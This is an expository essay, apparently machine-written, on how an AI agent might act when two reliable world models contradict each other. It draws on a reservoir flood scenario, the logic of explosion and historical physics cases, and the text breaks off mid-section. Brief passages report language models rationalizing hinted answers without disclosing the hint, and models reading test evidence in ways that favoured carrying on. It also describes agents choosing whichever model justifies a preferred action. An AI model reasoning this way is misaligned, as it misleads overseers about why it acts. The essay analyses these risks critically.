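# How an AI agent should act when its best world models contradict each other

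## Contradictory models and why a contradiction is a problem

An AI agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its world model is whatever it uses to predict the results of those actions. An agent may have several world models. Sometimes two of them have both predicted well but cannot both be true, and the agent has to act before anyone can find out which is wrong. Accepting everything both models imply would let it derive any conclusion by ordinary logic, but discarding one would mean losing a source of predictions that has worked.

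Researchers use "world model" in several senses. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, defines its core as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also defines the term by what the model does and leaves its architecture open. In this broad sense, a set of physical equations and a neural network fitted to past records can both be world models of the same river. A world model only makes predictions, and a part of the agent called the planner uses them to choose an action. The planner runs candidate actions through a world model, scores the predicted outcomes against the goal and selects one.

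A model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and states that it represents. One model of a river may have terms for soil moisture, snow and groundwater, while another has terms only for rainfall and river level. Models with different ontologies do not necessarily contradict each other. A road map and a geological map of the same valley share almost no terms, and both can be accurate. Two models are inconsistent when the statements they imply cannot all be true together, which can happen only if both imply something about the same matter.

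Two models can contradict each other even when both have a good record. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple models to the same daily record of runoff in *HydroTuring*, a suite of physics tests for river models. One model conserves water, while the other loses 15% of its water input to a sink that its outputs never report. They scored 0.97 and 0.93 on the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, and a widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good. The models give incompatible accounts of where the water goes, but they fit the runoff record almost equally well.

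### The reservoir

Suppose an agent runs a reservoir above a town and has two world models. P is a physical model that tracks water through soil, streams and river, and has the better record in heavy storms. S is a statistical model fitted to decades of rainfall and river levels, and has the better record in ordinary weather. Tonight P implies that the soil is saturated and that a flood is coming. S has no term for soil moisture, so it does not contradict P about the soil, but it does contradict P about the flood, because its forecast keeps the river below flood level all night. Part of the disagreement is whether tonight belongs with the heavy storms, so the agent cannot decide which model to follow from their records alone.

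The agent can hold the water, release part of it or release all it safely can. The losses, in arbitrary units that combine flood damage and wasted water, are these:

| Action | Loss if P is right | Loss if S is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 100 | 0 |
| Partial release | 35 | 10 |
| Full release | 10 | 30 |

P and S have real counterparts. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, compared models across the United States. On a standard set of smaller basins, a neural network had a median efficiency of 0.726, against 0.545 for the National Water Model, the physical model in operational use. For floods rarer than one in a hundred years, however, the network's estimates of peak flow were off by 59.4%. In the nationwide comparison the physical model caught roughly twice as many floods of the fifty-year class or above as another statistical system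 did. (The network in the first comparison ran on different weather data from the physical model, so the gap in fit is not purely a gap between methods.)

Li and colleagues show how a model like S could miss a flood altogether. They ran a flood-forecasting network, using its released weights, on storms scaled up to ten times the largest in the test record. The network predicted that only 35 mm of 526 mm of added rain, about 7%, would run off, although the soil in the test catchment could hold only 320 mm. A model with an exact water balance predicted that between 56% and 100% of the added rain would run off. The catchment was artificial and some of the network's inputs were stand-ins, so the network may have failed partly because it was operating far from its training data, as it also would be in a record storm.

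The example assumes that P is better in storms, which is not a general rule, and an operator would have to check it for the river in question. Li and colleagues found that physical models and AI models passed similar shares of their physics tests, 76% and 74%. For extreme heat, AI models can even do better. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39–45% of record-breaking temperatures in 2022 were higher than every forecast in the leading European physical ensemble, against 9–17% for one of the AI ensembles. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes earlier comparisons as seemingly in conflict.

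If there is time, the best answer is probably to merge P and S into a single better model. Yang and colleagues did something similar by training a physical model with machine-learning methods, and cut the network's error on the rarest flood peaks by about a third. But a reservoir agent that has to set the gates tonight has only its existing models, and must decide how to use them. *Community HydroAgent* (2026), which describes a flood-forecasting agent, suggests that a language model could decide when to rely on the physical simulation, when to call a machine-learning correction and when to ask an expert.

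### The proof of explosion

Suppose the agent pools its models and accepts as true everything that either of them implies. Let A be the statement "a flood is coming tonight", and let B be any other statement.

1. A. (P implies it.)
2. Not-A. (S implies it.)
3. A or B. (This follows from line 1, since an "or" statement is true if either half is.)
4. Therefore B. (Line 3 offers two possibilities and line 2 excludes the first.)

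In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, a result logicians call explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* credits the argument to the American logician C. I. Lewis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces it back to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. There is also a more general reason to accept explosion. On the usual definition, an inference is valid if the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. Contradictory premises cannot be true together, so any inference from them is valid.

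Now let B be "holding the water is safe". Line 3 becomes "a flood is coming or holding the water is safe", line 2 rules out the flood, and the agent has proved that holding the water is safe. By changing B, it can use the same four lines to prove that a partial release is safe, that a full release is safe, and that each of the three actions will drown the town. An agent built to act only on a proof of safety would find one for any action it considered. An overseer who asked to see the proof would receive a valid one, and checking its steps would not reveal that the premises are at fault.

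The agent also can't rely on finding every contradiction first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that large stores of information commonly become inconsistent, either through data entry mistakes or because they draw on several sources. It adds that no algorithm can detect logical falsehood in general. P and S happen to contradict each other on the one statement everybody is watching, but two large models could just as easily do so on something nobody thought to compare.

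The remedies in later sections interfere with the proof at different points:

- Discarding a model removes line 1 or line 2.
- Methods that keep contradictory information in separate parts allow both lines but never in the same part, so that line 4 lacks one of its premises.
- Paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, mostly refuse the step to line 4. Striking explosion off the list of valid rules would not be enough, because lines 3 and 4 would rebuild it.
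- Content-driven control, the philosopher John Norton's name for a practice he finds in physics, leaves all four lines valid and relies on knowledge of the subject to keep people from drawing the conclusion.
- Decision rules for choosing an action when the models disagree never assert line 1 or line 2 outright. They work from "if P is right" and "if S is right", as the loss table does.

### Agents that do not reason by logic

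Most current AI agents run on neural networks, which do not draw every logical consequence of what they have learned. A network can hold both P and S without ever inferring an unrelated falsehood from them. One could reasonably infer that explosion is a problem only for theorem-provers.

The same trouble arises in practice, because an agent with two contradictory models can pick, case by case, whichever one supports the action it already prefers. In the reservoir example, P and S rank every pair of the three actions in opposite orders. An agent that leans towards holding the water can cite S, on which holding causes no loss, and one that leans towards a full release can cite P. The agent can even defend the partial release, which is best on neither model, by using P to argue that it is better than holding and S to argue that it is better than a full release. An agent that may choose its model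 afresh for each comparison can therefore justify any ranking of the three actions.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this kind of reversal a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the value that a model assigns to a policy π. Two models T and T′ are "exploitable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J under T: J(π) > J(π′), while J under T′: J(π′) > J(π).

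The definition mainly concerns an agent's model and the true workings of its environment, but it applies to any pair of models, including P and S. The paper proves that if the agent may use any policy, including policies that change over time, then any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. So the reversal in the loss table is an example of a general pattern. If two models differ in any way that matters for action, a rich enough set of policies will include a pair that they rank in opposite orders. The theorem doesn't guarantee such a pair in a short list of options, like the three at the reservoir, so one has to check each list.

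This can go wrong even if the agent has no prior preference. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, restates the optimizer's curse, the result that a model's estimate for the option it ranks highest is too favourable on average, even if its estimates are unbiased for every option. This happens because an option is more likely to rank highest when the error in its estimate is in its favour. Adding a second model creates more chances for such errors. Suppose the reservoir agent credits each action with the lower of its two predicted losses. Holding then scores 0 and both releases score 10, so the agent holds the water, which is the only action that can lead to a loss of 100.

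There is some evidence that AI systems start from a favoured conclusion and then find reasons for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one answer. The models often switched to the hinted answer and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes of the networks' internal activity could predict the switch before any reasoning appeared, about as well as another language model could detect it from the finished text. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it is weak evidence of how often agents choose a world model because it supports the conclusion they favour, since these were small models answering quiz questions and the pressure came from outside. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a closer case in September 2026. In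 security tests with mixed signs of being simulated or real, some of its models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which the company calls biased reasoning.

The practical form is milder than true explosion in one respect, since the agent can defend only what some model supports, not any claim at all. But it may be harder for an overseer to deal with. A forecast from a well-tested model looks like a good reason, and on many other nights would have been one, so it attracts less attention than a proof of an absurdity.

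### Four situations that are easy to confuse

A single theory can contradict itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus without radiating energy, although the theory's own electromagnetic equations require them to radiate. It may be unclear how to divide such a theory into consistent parts that are still useful.

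Two models can contradict each other while each is consistent by itself, as in the reservoir case, which is the main subject of what follows. Its advantage over Bohr's case is that the agent knows in advance how to divide the statements, as long as it keeps track of which came from P and which from S.

A model can also contradict observation. If the agent follows S and the river gauge rises past flood level at midnight, the agent normally has to revise S. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for interactive puzzle games that stops its plan when a prediction fails, collects related counterexamples and repairs its model. Chu and colleagues treat the ability to revise a model on such evidence as the highest of their three levels of world modelling, and note that it is often hard to tell which component is at fault. Still, the observation shows that the model needs revision. When P and S disagree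 before the rain has reached the river, the agent has no such evidence, and by the time the gauge provides it, it may be too late to decide what to do with the gates.

The remaining situation is ordinary uncertainty about which model is true. It is easier than the others because the agent asserts only that P or S is true, whereas the pooling agent held that both are. Giving a flood a probability of 0.3 and no flood a probability of 0.7 involves no contradiction, so explosion does not arise. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats this uncertainty as part of a world model, which includes a belief over possible states of the world and a way to update it as observations arrive. The probabilities can also guide action. If P has a 0.3 chance of being right tonight, the expected loss is 30 for holding the water (0.3 × 100), 17.5 for a partial release and 24 for a full release,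 so the partial release has the lowest expected loss. The agent can no longer choose whichever model it likes, provided that it fixes the probabilities before it works out which action they lead to.

This method is sometimes right, but it assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and the reservoir agent has good reason to doubt that. P does worse in ordinary weather and S does worse in storms, so probably neither is a correct account of the river. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that none of the models under consideration is correct. The probability that P is true without qualification might then be close to zero, and so might the probability for S, though both models remain useful. It makes more sense for the agent to ask how likely P's forecast is to be right on a night like this one. Answering that requires a record of similar nights, and the record is short for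 the worst floods.

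## Historical cases: physicists who worked with contradictory theories

Physicists have sometimes had to work for decades with contradictory assumptions that nobody yet knew how to replace, as the reservoir agent must for one night. Three of the best-known cases studied by philosophers of science are Newtonian cosmology, Max Planck's theory of heat radiation and Niels Bohr's model of the atom. They are harder cases than the rival models of the atomic nucleus, which physicists use separately, because the contradictory assumptions seem to occur within one theory or even one calculation. John Norton used the cosmology and radiation cases to explain how people avoid explosion without changing their logic. Much of the later debate is about whether his explanation works, and whether the theories were contradictory at all.

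### Newtonian cosmology

Isaac Newton's theory of gravity works extremely well for the planets. The trouble starts when one applies it to an infinite universe evenly filled with matter, and asks what force gravity exerts on a small test mass somewhere inside. Norton (1992), in *A Paradox in Newtonian Gravitation Theory*, offers a proof that this force can have any size and any direction one likes. The proof uses two standard theorems:

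- A hollow spherical shell of matter exerts no net force on anything inside it.
- A solid ball of matter attracts things outside it, or on its surface, as if all its mass were at its centre.

Norton derives both results from a picture in which lines of force run through space, end only on masses and never cross. If there were a gravitational field inside an empty symmetrical shell, the lines would all have to run through the shell's centre and cross there. Lines can't cross in this picture, so there is no field inside the shell.

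The proof then takes four steps.

1. Choose any force F, in any direction.
2. Mark out a ball of cosmic matter that has the test mass on its surface and its centre in the direction of F. The ball pulls the test mass towards that centre. Its mass grows with the cube of its radius R and its attraction falls with the square, so the pull is proportional to R. It equals (4/3)πGρmR, where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density of matter and m the test mass. Some value of R therefore gives exactly F.
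3. Divide the rest of the universe into shells around the ball, all with the same centre. The test mass lies inside every shell, so none of them exerts a net force on it.
4. Add everything up. The total is F + 0 + 0 + …, which is F.

Anyone can repeat the steps with a different force and so prove that the force on the test mass both is and is not F. Norton remarks that, with a contradictory theory of gravity, Newton could have derived square or hexagonal planetary orbits.

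Norton sorts physicists' responses to the contradiction in Newtonian cosmology into three types. Some did not notice it, including Edward Milne and William McCrea, who built a Newtonian model of an expanding universe in the 1930s, and possibly Newton himself. Some knew about it and ignored the derivations they did not want, as Norton thinks Heckmann and Schücking did in 1955. Others changed the theory. In the 1890s, the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed that at very great distances gravity weakens faster than Newton's law predicts. But to preserve Newton's successes, the change had to be almost zero within the solar system, so observation could hardly determine its size, and Seeliger had no way to test his proposal.

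### Planck's radiation law

Around 1900, physicists were looking for a formula for how the energy of black-body radiation, the radiation inside a hot, closed cavity, divides among frequencies. Thermodynamics, statistical mechanics and classical electrodynamics (the pre-quantum theory of electric charges, magnetism and light) together gave the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which disagreed with experiment. Planck's law agreed with experiment. In *The Logical Inconsistency of the Old Quantum Theory of Black Body Radiation*, Norton (1987) describes how physicists derived Planck's law by adding a quantum postulate to the three theories without removing anything from them.

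The derivation combines results from two incompatible accounts of the electric oscillators that exchange energy with the radiation. From classical electrodynamics comes a formula that links the radiation to the oscillators:

u = (8πf²/c³) × U

Here u is the energy density of the radiation at frequency f, U is the average energy of an oscillator of that frequency, and c is the speed of light. Planck had derived this on the assumption that an oscillator's energy can vary continuously. The quantum postulate allows only the energies 0, q, 2q, 3q and so on, which gives an average at temperature T of

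U = q / (exp(q/kT) − 1)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Another classical result, Wien's displacement law, restricts the form that u can take. To satisfy it, q must equal hf, where h is a constant that physicists find by experiment. Putting the pieces together gives Planck's law:

u = (8πhf³/c³) / (exp(hf/kT) − 1)

But classical electrodynamics requires q to be zero, which makes U equal to kT. This classical value is about 5% too high when hf is a tenth of kT, and about 2,200 times too high when hf is ten times kT.

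Physicists avoided trouble by choosing which classical results to use in the quantum calculation. They used Wien's law and the formula linking u to U, and left out anything that asserted continuous energies. They never wrote this rule down. Albert Einstein came closest to justifying it. He thought that classical electrodynamics was true only of averages over time, and pointed out that, strictly speaking, one had to assume the link between u and U separately. According to Norton, most of the others treated the contradiction as an inconvenience that someone would eventually remove.

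Norton shows that Planck's law did not need the contradiction. He replaces classical electrodynamics with a short list of properties of radiation, none of which implies that energies are continuous:

- Radiation has no rest mass.
- It comes in different frequencies.
- Radiation of different frequencies and directions can mix and separate again at no cost in energy.
- The ratio of a beam's energy to its frequency is the same for all observers in uniform motion.

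These properties and thermodynamics are enough to derive Wien's law. Norton then derives Planck's law by adding the quantum postulate and the condition that radiation with h = 0 behaves classically. He conjectures, but does not prove, that this smaller theory is consistent.

In the smaller theory, h can take any value. Setting h to zero describes classical radiation, and setting it to the measured value describes the real world. So a classical result is safe to use in a quantum calculation if it holds for every value of h. The link between u and U passes this test, while U = kT fails because it holds only for h = 0. The physicists needed this rule some eighty years before Norton published it in 1987.

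The derivation of Planck's law needs both classical and quantum results, so physicists could not have simply kept the two sets apart. Norton raises this objection to one formal scheme for tolerating contradictions, and later formal reconstructions of these cases try to answer it by letting selected results pass between the sets.

### Bohr's atom

Experiments in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory suggested that an atom consists of electrons around a tiny, heavy nucleus. According to classical electrodynamics, an orbiting electron should lose energy and spiral into the nucleus, giving off light over a continuous range of frequencies. But atoms are stable, and hydrogen gives off light only at certain sharp frequencies, called its spectral lines. Bohr (1913) set out to explain these lines in *On the constitution of atoms and molecules*.

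Bohr kept ordinary mechanics and Coulomb's law, the inverse-square attraction between opposite charges, to describe the electron's orbit. But he denied that the electron radiates while it stays in one of its permitted orbits, and that mechanics could describe its jumps between them. Light is emitted only during a jump, and its frequency is the energy released divided by Planck's constant, h.

Ghins (2012), in *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom*, reconstructs the calculation. Let ω be the number of times per second that the electron goes round, and W the energy needed to pull it out of the atom. Mechanics and Coulomb's law give one relation between W and ω. Bohr added another, W = nhω/2, where n is a whole number. Together they eliminate the details of the orbit and leave only the energy of the nth orbit:

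W = 2π²me⁴ / (n²h²)

where m and e are the mass and charge of the electron. A jump from orbit n′ to a lower orbit n therefore gives light of frequency

ν = (2π²me⁴/h³) × (1/n² − 1/n′²)

For n = 2 this is the formula that Johann Balmer had already fitted to hydrogen's visible lines. The factor in front corresponds to the Rydberg constant, which physicists had only been able to measure. Bohr could now calculate it from h and the electron's mass and charge. With modern values for these, a jump from the third orbit to the second gives a wavelength of 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The formula also works for helium that has lost one of its two electrons. Its nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, so the factor in front becomes four times as large, and the result accounts for a set of lines named after the astronomer Edward Pickering. According to Ghins, the value for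 the Rydberg constant strongly impressed Einstein.

Physicists kept using classical electrodynamics after Bohr contradicted it, because they had nothing to replace it with. According to the philosopher Peter Vickers's *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, they used Bohr's theory to find the frequency of the light from an atom, then classical electrodynamics to work out what that light did next.

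### Content-driven control

One explanation for why explosion did not occur in these cases is that scientists tacitly reason with a weaker logic. Norton objects that their work shows no sign of this. Where he can identify a strategy, it comes from reasoning about the particular subject, and he calls it content-driven control.

The simplest example is a static, uniform Newtonian universe. Every place and direction in it is alike, so there is no particular direction in which a force on the test mass could point, and the force must be zero. The physicist accepts this result and ignores the derivations of other forces, although each is just as valid by ordinary logic. Symmetry does not determine the force in the expanding universe of Milne and McCrea, where exactly one particle moves without accelerating. Their model calculates the force in an ordinary way, using the same ball and shells as Norton's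 proof. Norton gives two reasons for preferring the force they arrived at. First, a finite ball of matter involves no contradiction, and as the ball grows without limit, the forces inside it approach the preferred ones. Second, the preferred forces produce exactly the motion that Einstein's theory of relativity implies for an expanding universe.

Norton admits that picking out results in this way looks arbitrary. He argues that a contradictory theory with a good empirical record is probably close to some consistent theory that would do about as well. Ideally, physicists would find that theory and switch to it, but if they can't, they can still try to work out some of its results. A result is then worth accepting because it would probably follow, at least approximately, from the unknown consistent theory. Following from the present theory is no reason to accept it, since a contradictory theory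 implies everything. Saatsi (2014), in *Inconsistency and scientific realism*, develops this approach into a general explanation of why contradictory theories can succeed.

It is hard to know what an unknown theory would imply. The best guide is probably a constraint that any acceptable successor would have to satisfy, such as conservation of water in the reservoir case. The network that Li and colleagues tested on extreme storms violated this constraint. At least 206 mm of the added rain could not have fitted in the soil, and little of it could evaporate during a storm, yet the network predicted far less runoff than that. An agent could reject that forecast without knowing the right model.

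Constraints like this depend on factual assumptions that may be wrong. The symmetry argument gives a force of zero only if the universe is static. Einstein assumed in 1917 that it was, but astronomers later found that it is expanding. A physicist who used the argument in 1917 would have reasoned correctly from a false assumption, and nothing in Newton's theory would have revealed the mistake.

It also helps to study simpler cases in which the theory is consistent, as Norton does with the finite ball. This method involves a hidden choice, because the forces depend on where one puts the ball's centre. If the centre is at position r₀, the force on a test mass m at position r is −(4/3)πGρm(r − r₀). But r₀ drops out when one subtracts the force on one test mass from the force on an equal one elsewhere, so the two masses move relative to each other in the same way wherever the centre is. A reasoner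 who does not know which derivation to trust can look for conclusions like this one, which do not depend on the arbitrary choice.

Norton's other reason, agreement with relativity, is convincing but of little use in advance, because it requires already having the better theory. The rule about h has the same drawback. Planck's and Bohr's contemporaries relied largely on experiment. They could compare the radiation law with measurements and Bohr's formula with known spectral lines, which would have exposed a bad choice of assumptions fairly quickly. The reservoir agent can also compare its models with past nights, but it has the fewest records for the extreme storms in which it most needs guidance.

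Under content-driven control, an agent can also commit the abuse described in the previous section, picking whichever model supports the action it already prefers. It could defend any such choice by appealing to its knowledge of rivers. An overseer can check a constraint the agent stated beforehand, such as a water balance, much more easily than an unwritten rule like that of the early quantum physicists.

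### Whether the theories were contradictory at all

The philosopher David Malament objected in 1995 that Norton's proof does not establish a contradiction. Vickers (2009), in *Was Newtonian Cosmology Really Inconsistent?*, explains the objection with the infinite series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. The series seems to add up to 0 when grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, and to 1 when grouped as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …. In fact it has no sum, and grouping the terms was a mistake. Norton's ball and shells similarly group the pulls of infinitely many masses. On Malament's view, then, Newton's theory gives no value for the force on the test mass, rather than many values.

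Norton accepted this, but replied that the contradiction returns if one assumes that some definite force acts on the test mass. Vickers argues that Newton's laws of motion already contain this assumption, since under these laws a body either accelerates under a force or does not accelerate. Newton's theory then implies both that a definite force exists and that none can. Vickers finds four contradictions in total, though not the one in Norton's original proof. Norton's revised paper, *A Paradox in Newtonian Cosmology II*, still describes the theory "in its original form" as inconsistent.

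A computer program that added up the pulls in some fixed order and stopped after a large number of terms would output a definite force, with no warning that the answer depended on the order.

Vickers also asks why these contradictions went unnoticed for two hundred years, although they take only a few steps to derive. He gives two reasons. Hardly anyone asked the question that exposes them, because nineteenth-century astronomers mostly did not study the universe as a whole, and those who did ask were confused about infinite series. Newton, on Vickers's reading, found that the calculation gave no answer. He took this to mean that the method had failed, when in fact no answer was possible, and then used symmetry to conclude that the force was zero. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius reasoned in the same way in 1909. If Vickers is right, neither man saw a contradiction, so the case gives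 less support to the idea that people can manage contradictions they know about, and more to the worry that they fail to notice them.

Ghins argues that Bohr's model of the atom contradicts the classical theory of electricity, which physicists also accepted, but does not contradict itself. The model takes only Coulomb's law from the classical theory and does not use the part that says orbiting electrons radiate. Norton's treatment of Planck likewise keeps only the few classical statements that the calculation needs. This is also a good way to combine models. The reservoir agent might take from P only its estimate of how much more water the soil can hold, without accepting everything else that P implies.

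A similar dispute concerns classical electrodynamics itself. Mathias Frisch argued that its standard equations imply both that an accelerating charge radiates energy and that it does not. Vickers (2008), in *Frisch, Muller and Belot on an Inconsistency in Classical Electrodynamics*, explains that the contradiction depends on a version of the force law that leaves out the charge's effect on itself, and that critics replied that the theory should include this effect.

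Vickers concludes that "is the theory inconsistent?" is a poor question, because the answer depends on which assumptions count as part of the theory. He prefers to ask which assumptions contradict each other, who believed them and how people reasoned with them. These questions suit the reservoir agent, which has to decide what to do with P and S whether or not they count as a single theory.

Vickers sees no great mystery in how people reasoned. Physicists who accepted Bohr's ideas regarded classical electrodynamics as an approximation to something undiscovered. Valid reasoning from roughly true premises can lead to badly wrong conclusions, so these physicists trusted their results less than their premises and checked them. Vickers's clearest illustration is the formula that Gustav Kirchhoff published in 1882 for light passing through a hole in a screen. It gives very accurate predictions,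 but it contradicts two of the assumptions used to derive it, one about the light in the hole and one about the light just behind the screen. Physicists use the formula piecemeal, applying it at a distance from the screen and ignoring what it implies close up.

Vickers adds that explosion is no danger in practice, because a scientist who reaches a contradiction stops and goes back. That seems a fair description of physicists. But an AI agent will stop only if its training or design makes it do so, and neither a physicist nor an agent can go back from an unnoticed contradiction.

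### Using a theory and believing it

Kevin Davey, another philosopher, denies that scientists ever tolerate contradictions. Martínez-Ordaz (2017), in *Holism, Inconsistency Toleration and Inconsistencies between Theory and Observation*, sets out Davey's argument to reply to it. Davey holds that a theory can explain things only if people are justified in believing it, and that nobody can be justified in believing a set of statements they know cannot all be true. In his view, when scientists discover a contradiction, they stop trusting the part of the theory that causes it and keep using a consistent remainder. If they cannot separate the two, they abandon the theory.

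One of Davey's examples is Mercury's orbit. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that the orbit's closest point to the Sun was moving by 38 arc-seconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers suggested that an unseen planet or a cloud of dust was responsible. Davey takes this as a sign that they had identified their beliefs about the matter near Mercury as the doubtful ones and trusted the rest. But the error was in Newton's theory. There was no such planet, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the motion by replacing Newton's account of gravity. So setting aside a suspect part can keep a theory useful elsewhere even when the real error is in the part that people kept.

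Martínez-Ordaz replies with a case in which scientists could not even agree on what might be wrong. Nuclear reactions in the Sun produce particles called neutrinos. In the 1960s the physicist John Bahcall calculated how many should reach the Earth. Ray Davis tried to detect them with a 100,000-gallon tank of dry-cleaning fluid, a mile underground in a disused mine in South Dakota. A neutrino occasionally turns a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon, which Davis could collect and count. By Davis's count, Bahcall's prediction was 2.5 times too high.

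The error could have been in the model of the Sun, the physics of the detector, the experiment or the theory of neutrinos. Physicists disagreed about which was wrong, and for about thirty years no correction removed the conflict. They still used the solar model to explain and predict the Sun's behaviour. The accepted solution, that neutrinos have mass and can change from one type to another, came only in 2001.

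Martínez-Ordaz also points out that the solar model and the detector relied on some of the same physics, so the measurement was not an independent check on the model. With Mercury, the theory behind the telescopes had no important overlap with the theory of gravity. As in the solar case, if the reservoir agent's software uses P to fill gaps in the river record, an overseer cannot use those parts of the record to decide between P and S.

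The neutrino case shows that Davey's two options are not the only ones, because physicists kept using a theory without knowing which part to remove. It does not show that anyone believed a contradiction. Nobody believed both that the predicted number of neutrinos was arriving as detectable particles and that less than half of that number was. Davey could say that physicists stopped trusting the solar model about neutrinos and relied on it for other things. Martínez-Ordaz calls this answer arbitrary, since scientists had expected the model to cover neutrinos. That may be a fair complaint about a scientific explanation, but for an agent, a model's bad record on one kind of prediction is reason enough not to rely on it for that kind. However, this does not help the agent when its decision depends on the kind of prediction in dispute.

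The case is also a warning about content-driven control, because experts' knowledge of the subject led them away from the right answer. Physicists suggested early on that neutrinos might have mass, and much of the field quickly rejected the idea because it conflicted with basic assumptions. Physicists also dismissed the proposal that neutrinos change type, and did so several times before accepting it. Using present knowledge to guess what a successor theory will imply works only if the successor keeps the assumptions the guess depends on.

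### How much the cases can prove

Planck's law and Bohr's formula for hydrogen are strong evidence that people can get accurate results while relying on theories that contradict each other. They refute the view that a contradiction makes a body of theory useless. But they don't show how often such work succeeds, because philosophers study Planck and Bohr precisely because they succeeded. A physicist who combined incompatible assumptions and got nowhere probably published little, and nobody wrote a case study about it, so we can't tell from the literature how many such attempts failed.

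There are also few clear cases. Bangu (2014) reviews Vickers's book *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, which examines eight supposed examples, including the early calculus. Bangu counts only two as clear contradictions. One is in a particular reading of Newtonian cosmology, and the other is a contradiction that the physicist Wolfgang Pauli derived from Bohr's postulates together with a further principle of the old quantum theory. Almost nothing in the book comes from biology or the social sciences, so the evidence is mostly about physics, where precise measurements often reveal mistakes.

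The physicists also worked under easier conditions than the reservoir agent, whose wrong decision about the gates may flood a town. When a formula for the light from hydrogen was wrong, they lost some time and could try another. Estimating how often piecemeal use or content-driven control fails would require a record of every attempt, whatever its outcome. Historians do not have such a record for physics, but the operator of an AI agent could start one by logging each time the agent's models disagree, what the agent does and what happens afterwards.

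## Rival models of one system used side by side

Physicists have used two contradictory models of the atomic nucleus for more than seventy years. The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid whose protons and neutrons interact strongly, like the molecules of a liquid. In the shell model, these particles move almost independently of one another. Each model is internally consistent and works well for some purposes, so this case is closer to the reservoir agent's P and S than Planck's law or Bohr's atom is.

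### The liquid drop and the shells

The liquid-drop picture dates from the 1930s. According to Heyde (2013), physicists came to it from the idea that protons and neutrons interact strongly, which helped to explain how nuclei absorb and scatter neutrons. It later gave them a theory of nuclear fission. The model leads to a formula for a nucleus's binding energy, the energy needed to pull all its nucleons apart. In one common version, a nucleus with A nucleons, Z of them protons, has a binding energy in millions of electronvolts (MeV) of

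B = 15.75A − 17.8A^(2/3) − 0.711Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7(A − 2Z)²/A

The first term is proportional to the volume of the drop, because each nucleon attracts only its neighbours. The second corrects for nucleons at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third for the electric repulsion between protons. The fourth is a quantum correction for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons, and has no counterpart in an ordinary liquid. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, explains that physicists find the four coefficients by fitting the formula to the measured binding energies of many nuclei.

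For lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, the formula gives 1,624 MeV, less than 1% below the measured value of 1,636 MeV. The model also helps explain alpha decay, in which a heavy nucleus emits two protons and two neutrons together. But according to FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model*, it cannot explain a nucleus's spin, magnetic moment or gamma decay, or why some nuclei are much more stable than their neighbours.

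The shell model does explain these differences in stability. Nuclei are unusually stable if their number of protons or neutrons is 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126, known as the magic numbers. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, both magic numbers, which is why the liquid-drop formula underestimates its binding energy. In the shell model, each nucleon moves in an average potential produced by all the others, and the nucleons fill energy levels from the lowest up. Each level can hold a fixed number of nucleons, and a nucleus is especially stable when every level below a large energy gap is full.

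The positions of the gaps depend on spin-orbit coupling, which makes a nucleon's energy depend on whether its spin points the same way as its orbital motion. For example, the first 20 protons fill the lowest levels, and the next level has 14 places. Strong spin-orbit coupling splits that level into a lower part with 8 places and a higher part with 6. The lower part is full at 20 + 8 = 28 protons, and the next protons have to go into levels above a gap.

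*A New Fundamental Duality in Nuclei and its Implications for Quantum Mechanics* (Abbas, 2008) describes how the liquid drop model requires nucleons to interact strongly, while the shell model requires them to interact weakly and move independently. A molecule in a liquid keeps colliding with its neighbours, but a nucleon in a shell keeps to its own orbit through the whole nucleus. Anyone who combined the two models could prove that nucleons both do and do not keep to their orbits, and could then prove any statement from that contradiction.

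The shell model was also incomplete, so physicists could not remove the contradiction by declaring it true and the liquid drop a rough approximation. Kim (2026), in *New Developments in Light-Front Nuclear Structure*, recounts how experiments in the Netherlands and France exposed gaps in the shell model's picture of independent nucleons. Later work at the Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia drew attention to pairs of nucleons that come very close together and move at high speed relative to each other. Physicists kept the shell model because it still worked for its earlier purposes.

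### Deriving the shells from realistic forces

Physicists had to add strong spin-orbit coupling to the shell model as an assumption. They also have realistic nuclear forces, which they construct from more basic theory and fit to data such as the scattering of one nucleon off another. These forces can be very strong at short distances and differ greatly from the shell model's smooth average potential. In *From spin to pseudospin symmetry*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed how these forces can lead to the shell model.

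Their method depends on resolution, which is how much short-distance detail a description explicitly includes. They started from realistic forces between pairs and triples of nucleons. They then lowered the resolution in small steps with a mathematical transformation that weakens the links between low-energy and high-energy states. At each step they calculated the energy levels of single protons in tin-132, a nucleus with 50 protons and 82 neutrons.

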